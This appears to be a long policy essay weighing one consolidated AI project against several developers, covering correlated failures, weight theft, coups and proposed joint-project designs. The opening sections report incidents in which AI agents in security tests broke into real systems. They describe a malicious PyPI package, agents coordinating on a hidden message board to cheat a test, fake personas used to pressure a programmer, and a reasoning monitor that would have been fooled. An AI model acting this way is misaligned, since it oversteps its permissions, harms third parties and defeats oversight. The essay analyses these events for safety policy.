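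### Why the models kept going

An open connection let the models reach real computers, but a careful person who noticed that a target was real would have stopped. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, after studying the models' reasoning and rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. It now also blames the models' recklessness in pursuing a task and their biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

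Claude Mythos 5 showed both faults most clearly. To win its exercise, it published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account there, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried to find money to buy a number, then found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. The model used a password from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

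Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described this as a simulation. But when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning to detect sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the incident because that reasoning persuaded it too.

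OpenAI's Hugging Face breach began differently, because its models had to break out of a closed environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they did it. Agents working on separate tasks began leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages, using it as a message board. They shared ways of reaching the internet, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". On 10 July one agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials. Within two days, agents had used previously unknown flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers.

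Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet use in late May, but the people handling a related incident in July didn't realise how much it mattered.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how they had found it, although OpenAI's version did not.

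The incident at AISI also involved an impossible or nearly impossible task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that faulty instructions sometimes made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. One agent invented several people and used them to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI adds that the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

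Three organisations, running different tests, saw models keep trying when they should have given up. This tendency is a more worrying shared cause of failure than Irregular's open connection, because developers can't remove it by changing supplier. It may come from reinforcement learning, which the developers all use to reward models for completing tasks. OpenAI found that training had reinforced a related habit in one of the models involved, which increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of its tools.

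The evidence from Anthropic is weaker. Anthropic found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but the bias didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause. If reinforcement learning is responsible, a cause like that could make all five developers lose control of their models in the same generation.

### Real differences between models

AISI's test is the best comparison of different developers' models under the same conditions. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. All the models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

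| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the rules | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One agent was responsible for most of the 17 actions. If the models had shared every fault, the runs that went wrong would have been spread much more evenly across them. But the less capable models may have behaved well only because they lacked the ability to come up with anything worse.

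The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. One developer's failure can therefore help cause another's even if their models have no fault in common, and the arithmetic of shared causes does not account for this.

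In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents worked together and adopted goals from one another, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone. Thousands of copies of one model can therefore fail together more completely than models from separate developers, which have fewer chances to communicate.

Yet models from the same developer can differ widely. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the original incidents, Opus 4.7 and an internal research model each identified their target as a real company, but Opus 4.7 carried on and the research model stopped. Its stopping was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

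A single developer could therefore keep some variety by running several different models, as Cloudflare did by accident with two versions of its traffic software. It would probably have less variety than five separate developers, since the same staff would train and check all the models. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 partly because Anthropic had changed its training, so the gap between them reflects progress as well as variety.

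None of this gives a value for r, which is probably different for each kind of failure. It was close to 1 for Irregular's open connection, at least among the developers that used the affected tests, and much lower for what the models did in AISI's exercise. As a rough judgement, r for serious failures may lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Five developers would then be equivalent to 2.8 independent ones at the low end of that range and 1.7 at the high end. If r is 0.5, each developer has a 10% chance of failure, and harm rises with the square of the share of developers that fail, then average harm is 6.4% of the maximum with five developers, 7.8% with two and 10% with one. Going from two developers to one would still increase average harm more than going from five to two.

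## How bad could a failure at a single project be?

When two developers merge into one, nobody is left to take over or raise the alarm if that one fails. How much this matters depends on the failure. A rival can't do much for a developer whose model weights have just been stolen, but it might be the main obstacle to a chief executive who wants to seize power.

### Theft of the weights

To steal a model, a thief has to get into the developer's systems, copy the weights and run them on suitable chips. Forethought describes the break-in using the idea of an attack surface, all the places where an attacker might get in. Part of this surface grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems and perhaps its own models to protect. The rest grows with the total number of people and buildings. Merging several projects therefore shrinks the attack surface unless the merged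 project is much bigger than all of them combined.

A single project could spend more on security than any one of several competing projects, and its ties to the US government would probably give it the best protection the government has. But the government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, and cheaper security technology would help them all.

Centralising might also provoke stronger attacks. One commenter on the essay argued that a merger would give China more reason to believe that AGI matters above everything else and that the United States wants to dominate. China might then send better hackers, and send them before the project had finished building its defences. Criminals and terrorists can't increase their efforts nearly as much, so Forethought thinks that centralising is more likely to keep weights away from them than from China.

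Scher, who made the urn argument, replied with a counterexample. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of breaching a single project. With three projects, they have to divide their efforts, so their chance against each falls to 33%, but their chance of breaching at least one rises to 70% (1 − 0.67³). Scher also expects security to vary between companies, which lets hackers pick the weakest, whereas a government running a single project would probably care about security at least as much as the average company does.

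The result depends heavily on the made-up figures, as these variations show.

| Assumption | Chance of breaching the single project | Chance of breaching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Scher's figures | 50% | 70% |
| Half of each company's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud supplier | 50% | 57% |
| Each of the three has a 21% risk | 50% | 51% |
| Hackers succeed 90% of the time against any project | 90% | 99.9% |

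Scher assumes that a theft from one of three projects is as bad as a theft from the only project. That is reasonable if the thief wants help with a biological weapon, because one capable model is enough. If the harm depends on how much of the industry's work the thief gets, the average loss is 33% with three projects and 50% with one. Scher also assumes that the three models are equally capable, but concedes that this is unrealistic. The company with the weakest security may also have a weaker model.

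For government hackers, the last row may be closest to the truth. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that rates both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop a government's best hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic said in its August risk report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, had good enough security against such attackers. If so, a merger would do little to stop China from stealing a model unless it also brought much better security.

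The further a model is ahead of those anyone can download, the more a thief gains by stealing it. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the frontier, so stealing the best model today gives the thief roughly a half-year head start. If a single project used its pooled computing power to get two years ahead of open-weight models, the thief's head start would be about two years. The larger lead that supporters of a merger hope for would therefore make a successful theft more harmful.

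Having several developers helps most after a model's weights have been stolen. A thief can use the weights to search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those prompts against every copy in service. If only one developer exists, everybody depends on the stolen model. Competing developers give customers other models to switch to, although some attacks carry over between models.

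Thieves can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to three American agencies, six companies based in China extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A single project would have no rivals to take its customers, so it could refuse to sell access to its best model and prevent most of this copying. But keeping the model to itself would also make it easier to seize power.

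### A misaligned model with no equal

Suppose a developer trains a model that has unintended aims, fails to detect them in testing, and uses the model on its own computers. A rival probably couldn't have prevented the flaw, and pressure from rivals may have made it more likely. But a rival's researchers might find the flaw if they get to test the model, and a rival's AI might help people respond once the model starts doing damage.

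The July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is a small example. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models hosted by commercial developers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines instead.

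If one developer had made every available model and kept all the weights private, Hugging Face would have had to ask that developer to lift its safeguards. A second frontier developer with the same safeguards wouldn't have helped, because Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself. A slightly older one was good enough. But attackers can run such models too. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, came from the same series as the model Hugging Face used.

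For loss of control, the bigger question is whether an aligned AI could stop a misaligned one of similar ability. Hadshar's worry about a misaligned AI with no equally capable rival depends on the aligned AI often succeeding, while Scher's urn argument depends on it usually failing. A short calculation shows how often the aligned AI would have to succeed for a second project to make the world safer.

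Let each project have the same chance, p, of building a misaligned AI, and suppose that such an AI takes control unless an aligned one stops it. With a single project, the chance of disaster is p. With two projects, let b be the chance that both AIs are misaligned. The chance that exactly one is misaligned is then 2(p − b). If the aligned AI fails to stop the misaligned one with probability q, the chance of disaster is

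b + 2(p − b)q

This equals p when q is one half, so two projects are safer than one if an aligned AI would stop a misaligned one more than half the time. This threshold doesn't depend on p. It doesn't depend on b either, unless the two projects always succeed or fail together, in which case a second project changes nothing. People can therefore agree on the threshold even if they disagree about how hard alignment is or how alike developers are.

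The threshold is higher with more projects. If five independent projects each have a 10% chance of building a misaligned AI, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. To bring the risk down to 10%, the aligned AIs would have to stop the misaligned ones about three-quarters of the time. That may be easier than it sounds, because the calculation ignores any advantage four aligned AIs would have over one.

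Nobody knows whether AI can meet either threshold. In the 2026 incidents, it was mostly people and ordinary security software that stopped the models, which were trying to complete tasks rather than take control. A single project could also use its own older models to monitor its newest one. But they would be less capable, and because the same staff would have trained them, they might share its blind spots.

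### A seizure of power

Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and they can fail if enough of those people refuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that power is spread out today partly because economies and states need people's labour, thinking and consent. If AI can replace all three, whoever controls it needs far fewer people to cooperate.

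The leader of an AI project who wanted to seize power would first need better AI than anyone else has. Competition makes this difficult because a developer that doesn't sell its best systems loses customers to one that does. Forethought expects a project without rivals to have much less reason to sell, so it could keep its best models to itself while everyone else had only weaker ones.

A leader with enough control over training could also give the project's models a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally in tests and everyday work but helped the leader when an opportunity came. If the army, the police and the civil service all used these models, a single secret loyalty could reach all of them. The leader would have to corrupt other companies' models too if these institutions used several developers. Rivals would also employ experts who knew how to look for a secret loyalty and had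 a good reason to expose one.

Today the leader would also have to get past the project's staff. Dozens or hundreds of people can see part of the work behind a major model release. Suppose 100 people each have a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one does is more than 99%. If AI took over most of the research and only five people still understood the work, the chance would be 23%.

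Automation could leave fewer people to object at every developer, however many developers there are. Sam Altman has set 2028 as OpenAI's target for fully automating the work of improving AI. Human researchers are expensive and may slow an automated process down, so a developer that keeps them could fall behind its rivals. A single project could more easily keep them on as a safeguard, which favours consolidation. But its leaders would also lose less by dismissing them, because the researchers couldn't take their knowledge to a competitor.

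Automation might help with oversight too, since developers could use AI to audit models and report misconduct if they could trust the auditing AI. They might also need more people for a while, because each researcher would get more done with AI.

Forethought reasons that a single project would also have closer ties to the government, because one president has limited attention to divide among projects. Those ties would give the project access to resources besides AI, possibly including intelligence and military support. They would also make the government and the project less independent of each other, so neither could easily restrain the other. The project's leaders might use it to take over the government, or a president might use it to stay in power.

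Several projects would have several leaders, any of whom might try to seize power. That would be a weakest-link risk if one leader could succeed alone, but rival projects with similar AI would make success less likely. Rival projects would help most before a coup, by exposing the plan or giving its opponents equally capable AI. After a successful coup, the new rulers could close them.

Rivals offer much less protection if one developer gets far ahead. Forethought is very concerned that a project that automates its own research could improve its AI so quickly that no one else could compete. There might still be five companies, but only one would have AI that could support a coup. For this risk, the gap between the leader and the next-best developer matters more than the number of developers. The leaders might also cooperate to take power, which would be easier with two or three projects than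 with ten.

### What 272 experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks from AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or severe harm to democracy across the world. The study used a three-round Delphi process, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

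| Risk | Severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | Chance with practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Nearly a quarter of the experts (23.5%) also put power centralisation among their three biggest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes.

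The comparison between the last two rows matters most for consolidation, because a merger would aim to reduce harmful competition but would concentrate power. Saeri and colleagues found almost no difference between the two risks without new safeguards. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, at 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 12.0% to 21.6% for competition. The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk from competition more than the risk from power centralisation. This slightly favours keeping several developers and regulating competition between them, since the experts seem to regard concentrated power as harder to fix.

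But the evidence is weak. The power centralisation category includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so an expert could have rated it highly without thinking about coups or a single project. The threshold of a $100 billion loss is also far less severe than a permanent dictatorship. Different experts may have pictured different safeguards, because the study described them only briefly. The percentages are expert opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

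### The same mistake everywhere

The least dramatic failure is an accidental error. Suppose a widely used model regularly writes code with a subtle security flaw. Companies put the code into payment systems, hospitals and power stations, and months later an attacker discovers the flaw. The attacker can get into some of those systems if the companies use five different models, but may be able to get into most of them if they all use the same one.

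Comparing answers with a rival's model can also reveal an error before anyone exploits it. In the earlier example of two models that each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the second repeats between six and 60 of the first one's mistakes. A customer who compared their answers would have reason to investigate the other 40 to 94, whereas a second copy of the first model would repeat most of the 100.

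The error is also harder to correct when there is only one developer. Customers cannot switch to a rival's model while they wait for a fix, and going back to an older model may not help, because it may have the same flaw.

### The brittle chokepoint

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against restricting AI. They criticise what they call nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people and organisations can get powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models. They argue that relying on such policies makes society brittle, because one leak of the weights or one failed alignment technique could defeat the policies.

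These policies also reduce competition, so more products depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as Windows computers shared the flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access needed for safety research.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, whatever advice an AI gives. Governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which works whichever model the attacker used. They can also help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software before attackers do.

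In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match frontier models within months. They argue that if restrictions only provide a few months' delay, a society that relied on them would be unprepared when they failed, and the damage would be greater.

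Relying on a chokepoint instead of preparing for harm also trades frequent small failures for rare large ones. Suppose a chokepoint has a 10% chance of breaking in a decade, and an unprepared society would then suffer 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 10 units. Suppose also that some harm is certain without the chokepoint, but a prepared society can keep it to 5 units. Preparation is then better, though the chokepoint would be better if preparation could only keep the harm to 30 units.

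Supporters of restriction can reply that preparation does little against the worst weakest-link risks. A society can recover from a wave of cyberattacks, but a plan that depends on recovery is no use if one released pathogen or escaped AI could kill nearly everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that defending against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would require central control, and that making AI widely available could make one harder to contain.

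Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They argue that an AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would first fail at less important work, and people would shut it down and redesign it. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, since models misbehaved in security tests and developers responded. But those tests were supposed to be harmless, and the models broke into real companies. A model that deliberately hid its aims could also pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that AI is also getting better at detecting deception.

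Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest when the threat is misuse, because an attacker who obtains the model still has to get past other obstacles. It is weaker when the threat is an AI that takes control by itself. The case also applies to several projects, since five licensed developers are also a chokepoint if nobody else may use their best models. A government could combine restriction with resilience, but Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restriction will draw attention away from the slower, less satisfying work of building resilience.

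### Forethought's verdict

Forethought concludes that centralising is probably net bad because it would concentrate power. It doubts that the benefits would outweigh this, since regulation could reduce racing between Western companies and the government could help several projects protect their weights. But it is very uncertain, and lists several assumptions that could reverse its conclusion. Events since 2024 bear on some of them.

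| What would favour a single project | Where this stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several projects can't protect their weights, but one can | The leading companies can't reliably keep out state hackers, though nobody has made them meet the necessary standard |
| Governments can't regulate racing between Western companies | The White House accord is voluntary, so this remains plausible |
| China can't speed up much in response to a merger | Untested; Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average |
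| Someone designs a single project that sells its AI widely and can't easily support a coup | Forethought had seen no convincing design |
| Misalignment or the spread of world-ending weapons is a much bigger danger than concentrated power | Disputed; Forethought doubted this but hadn't modelled it |
| A very good single project is achievable, or only bad versions of several projects are | Unclear, because both depend on the government doing its job well |
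| Centralisation will happen anyway | Five American frontier developers remain |

The first two rows look somewhat more favourable to a single project than they did in 2024, because companies' security is weak and binding regulation has been slow. But neither row shows that a merger would do better. The government that has not yet required strong security or enforced safety rules would probably have to run or oversee the single project.

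Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A well-run single project could be safer than several reckless companies, and several well-regulated companies could be safer than a project controlled by a few people close to the president. Forethought would therefore rather improve whichever arrangement exists than push for centralisation. One such improvement would be developing ways to detect secret loyalties.

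Much of the remaining disagreement is about the relative size of two risks, a coup by a lone project and misalignment. In the earlier example in which any misaligned AI does full harm, two projects are safer than one if a lone project is more likely to seize power than any given project is to build a misaligned AI. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so even a moderate risk of a coup would be enough to favor two projects. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 50% would prefer two projects only if they thought a lone project was more likely than not to seize power. But if an aligned AI would stop a misaligned one more than half the time, two projects are safer even with no risk of a coup.

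## How do proposals for pooled compute and joint projects limit the damage?

In 2024, Forethought had seen no convincing design for a single project that sells its AI widely and can't easily support a coup. Several people have tried to design one. Others have designed joint projects that leave existing developers in business, or that only pool compute, which means putting AI chips and data centres under one shared owner or controller, regardless of who uses them.

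Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an institution that would be the only one in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Two other plans take their name from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where governments share machines that few could afford alone. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a public laboratory under European governments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wants companies and countries around the world to merge their efforts in stages.

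Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In a sixth design, one body does all the pre-training, and more than five companies can adapt and sell the resulting models.

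| Design | What it pools | Who controls it | May others train frontier models? | What should contain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Researchers, compute and models at one site | Member states, under a treaty | No | Isolation from the internet; work stops if safety is unproven |
| CFG's CERN for AI | Public money, compute and staff | A board of member governments | Yes | Security tiers and staged release |
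| Brundage's CERN for AI | Security work, then safety research, then compute and algorithms | A growing coalition of companies and countries | Yes, but the project aims to be far ahead | Secure data centres, built before the models that need them |
| Belfield's partnership | Allied frontier training runs | The United States, allies and companies | Until the partnership absorbs them | Secure facilities, backed by inspections and chip controls |
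| Intelsat for AGI | Money, compute and models | Members vote by investment, with 52% for the United States | Only with permission | Kill switches and divided weights |
| Single pre-training body | Pre-training and tests for catastrophic risks | One closely monitored body | No, but they may adapt its models | A ban on selling AI or using it for anything else |

### Outlawing every rival

Under MAGIC, member states would ban any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so the cap would have banned a model already on sale in 2023. Cloud companies would enforce the cap, since they already record the size of their customers' jobs. Members would also stop selling advanced chips to non-member countries and lower the cap as better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computing.

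The consortium would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe. It would then extend those designs slowly, stopping whenever it could no longer prove them safe. If it worked, this proposal would reduce weakest-link risks, which depend on the least careful developer, more than any other, because it would leave one cautious developer where there are now nine. *Taking control* (2023), which argues for the same consortium, adds that the cap would let the consortium do research without being locked into a race.

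But everyone would then depend on a single consortium staying cautious. Staff would face background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. These rules would make theft harder, but they would also silence the people most likely to notice that the consortium had grown careless.

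Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single site, and they suggest an alternative: a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The network would restore much of the variety of today's field without the commercial race, though each extra site would give thieves another target. They leave aside how governments would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it.

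### Adding a developer instead

CFG's laboratory would make frontier AI development less consolidated. European countries and Canada would found it, and American and Chinese companies could carry on with their own work. If it reached the frontier, there would be ten frontier developers instead of nine. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar proposal for "bridge powers", countries caught between the United States and China, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

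The laboratory CFG proposes would have difficulty reaching the frontier. CFG estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years, while Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars. A laboratory on the smaller budget might still be useful for safety research, and CFG would reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's resources for basic work on making AI reliable and understandable.

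To limit the damage from a dangerous model, the laboratory would tighten access to its models as they become more capable. It would publish the weights of early models, license later ones to vetted companies, and eventually keep the weights private and sell only access. A separate plan would specify in advance which capabilities trigger tighter oversight. Governments would set strategy through their board, advised by two independent expert panels, but stay out of daily decisions.

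Agreeing on triggers early is sensible, because officials would otherwise have to invent new checks in the middle of a crisis. But this laboratory would face the same pressure as any other developer in a race, because each time it tightened its rules, it would risk falling behind rival companies that hadn't.

### Merging in stages

Brundage compares today's developers to builders who each put up a whole building alone, without all the expertise they need, because law or mistrust stops them from working together. The best security engineer helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

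The merger would begin with security. Companies could share a guarded site and its power supply while each kept its own chips, which would pool compute without merging any developers. They would then test one another's models and agree on common rules for when it is safe to train a more capable one. They would combine their computing power and algorithms only after these steps, to build AI that goes well beyond human ability.

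Brundage wants the project to reach level 5 on RAND's security scale before it pools capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 in December 2026, so the later stages are far off. Still, governments would get better security and more safety testing even if the merger went no further. The main drawback of this order is that companies on one site would share a common cause of failure, much as AWS's customers in Northern Virginia did.

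Brundage proposes to counter concentrated power by keeping the capabilities in one place but spreading out the decisions. The public would help decide how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept, and the riskiest decisions would need approval from more groups. Randomly chosen citizens might make some of these decisions, because a country with its own secret project could use its vote to slow down the shared project.

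The plan has large gaps. Brundage is unsure what to do about military AI, and accepts that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy and would need a way to close gracefully. Brundage also thinks that even a relatively reckless version of the final stage may be safer than letting companies continue as they are. That claim is more doubtful, because a reckless project with everyone's computing power would have failures as severe as any single project's, and would take little of the care that is supposed to make them rare.

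### Votes, keys and kill switches

MacAskill's design is meant to stop the United States from taking over a project it mostly pays for. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight would hold 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules without joining would get 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

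Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on its aims, such as a rule that it can't be loyal to one country or person.

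The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks. Companies may buy shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise from 52% to about 68% (52 ÷ 77). The United States could then reach two-thirds by itself, and would be restrained only by needing the support of five other founders. The list of major decisions also leaves out starting a training run, although a general policy on scaling would need a two-thirds vote of the members.

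Physical controls would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six founders would have to agree to unlock them.

Dividing the weights protects stored copies well. If a thief had an independent 30% chance of stealing each founder's share, the chance of stealing at least six of the nine would be 2.5%. But chips must use the weights whenever the model runs, and Brundage points out that the best-protected parts of current chips can't hold a full-size model. A thief would therefore target the data centre, and so would an American government that had decided to break the treaty.

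Kill switches that any one founder can use create a different problem, which is needless shutdowns. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 2% chance per year of shutting the project down by mistake or to win an argument. The project would then face a 17% chance of a needless shutdown every year (1 − 0.98⁹). This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that here the error is stopping, which is usually the safer mistake. But a needless shutdown about every six years would give the United States, where half the machines would be located, a reason to disable the switches.

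MacAskill also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead long enough to allow a pause later. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over its development. That is a bad trade if the members get their lead and then don't pause.

MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, whereas Forethought's 2024 essay concluded that centralising was probably harmful. The essay was mainly about a project close to one government, and MacAskill wants several governments involved, partly so that they can restrain that one. Neither conclusion is firm, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work on Intelsat for AGI as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

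### One trainer, many sellers

The sixth design would give one central body a monopoly over pre-training but restrict its other activities. The body would train the models, test them for catastrophic risks and build AI agents to help with its own research. It couldn't sell AI services, charge customers monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying. Western developers would no longer race to train larger models, but customers could still choose among several companies.

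If one company adapted the shared model badly, only its own customers would suffer, while a flaw from pre-training or a secret loyalty could reach every company's customers. Adapting the model might remove some shared flaws, but Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested systems built on the same underlying model, which suggests that nobody should rely on adaptation to remove them.

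The central body would also keep the most dangerous capability for itself. Its research agents could help it build better models, and no rival could legally do the same. A ban on selling AI would limit its income and its influence over customers, but wouldn't stop its leaders from using those agents secretly. Outsiders would have to check every day how the body used its computers, so the design depends on inspection as much as on the division of work.

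### Should the government take over?

The US government could create a single project without a treaty. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it would be wise.

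The government might not have to nationalise any company. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and can control who gets scarce materials. The government could in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models by claiming most of the advanced chips for its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse says the law appears to allow this, but notes that people dispute whether a president could do it in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

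Security is the best argument for a government takeover. RAND found that companies may need state help to keep determined governments from stealing their models. A single project could also set one standard for when to pause, and no domestic rival could force it to weaken that standard by ignoring it. Governments have led the development of other strategic technologies, including nuclear weapons and spaceflight.

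Opponents reply that a government project would be only as careful as the people a president appoints. If a president chose someone who dismissed the dangers, no private developer would be left to do better. The government would also oversee itself. The White House's decision to stop CAISI, its own testing body, from publishing model assessments lends some support to this objection.

Forethought pointed out that the government could also help several companies protect their weights. The case for a takeover therefore depends on whether such help would fail and whether the government would run a project well.

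### Who could stop a government project?

Hastings-Woodhouse would give several groups the power to stop the project or raise an alarm. The last column below lists who might be able to enforce each safeguard if the project's leaders resisted.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Who might enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer halts need senior approval | Staff, while people still run the training |
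| Binding board | Experts must approve each major step in developing a model | Courts, if Congress gives the board legal authority |
| Audit | A special inspector general examines how the project manages risk | Congress, through hearings and budgets |
| Dissent channel | A panel outside the employee's chain of command must resolve a safety objection | Courts, if whistleblower law covers it |
| Plan for an internal coup | Officials prepare emergency shutdowns or military action | The armed forces |

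The emergency pause is based on a practice in Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. An employee who suspected danger would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of stopping. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause to the project's risk and compliance teams. If the threat seemed real, the board would make the final decision.

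Giving everyone this power would produce false alarms. If each of 500 technical staff had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising one in a given month, the chance of at least one would be 39%. The project could tolerate this because stopping for an hour would delay it very little. Automation is the larger weakness, because employees can't report what they no longer see. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, and therefore recommends a hard limit on how much AI speeds up research.

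The board would vote before and after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave it new access or powers. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to cause long pauses, since nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than those of 2025.

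These votes would need a supermajority. In the earlier example of five people judging a harmful step, a simple majority wrongly approves it 3% of the time. Requiring four of the five to agree cuts that to 0.3%, but raises the chance of wrongly blocking an equally good step from 3% to 18%. This is worthwhile when a wrong approval could be irreversible. These figures assume that the members judge independently, but the few organisations with suitable experts may share blind spots.

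One model for the AI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations about America's nuclear weapons facilities, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board the power to forbid a training run.

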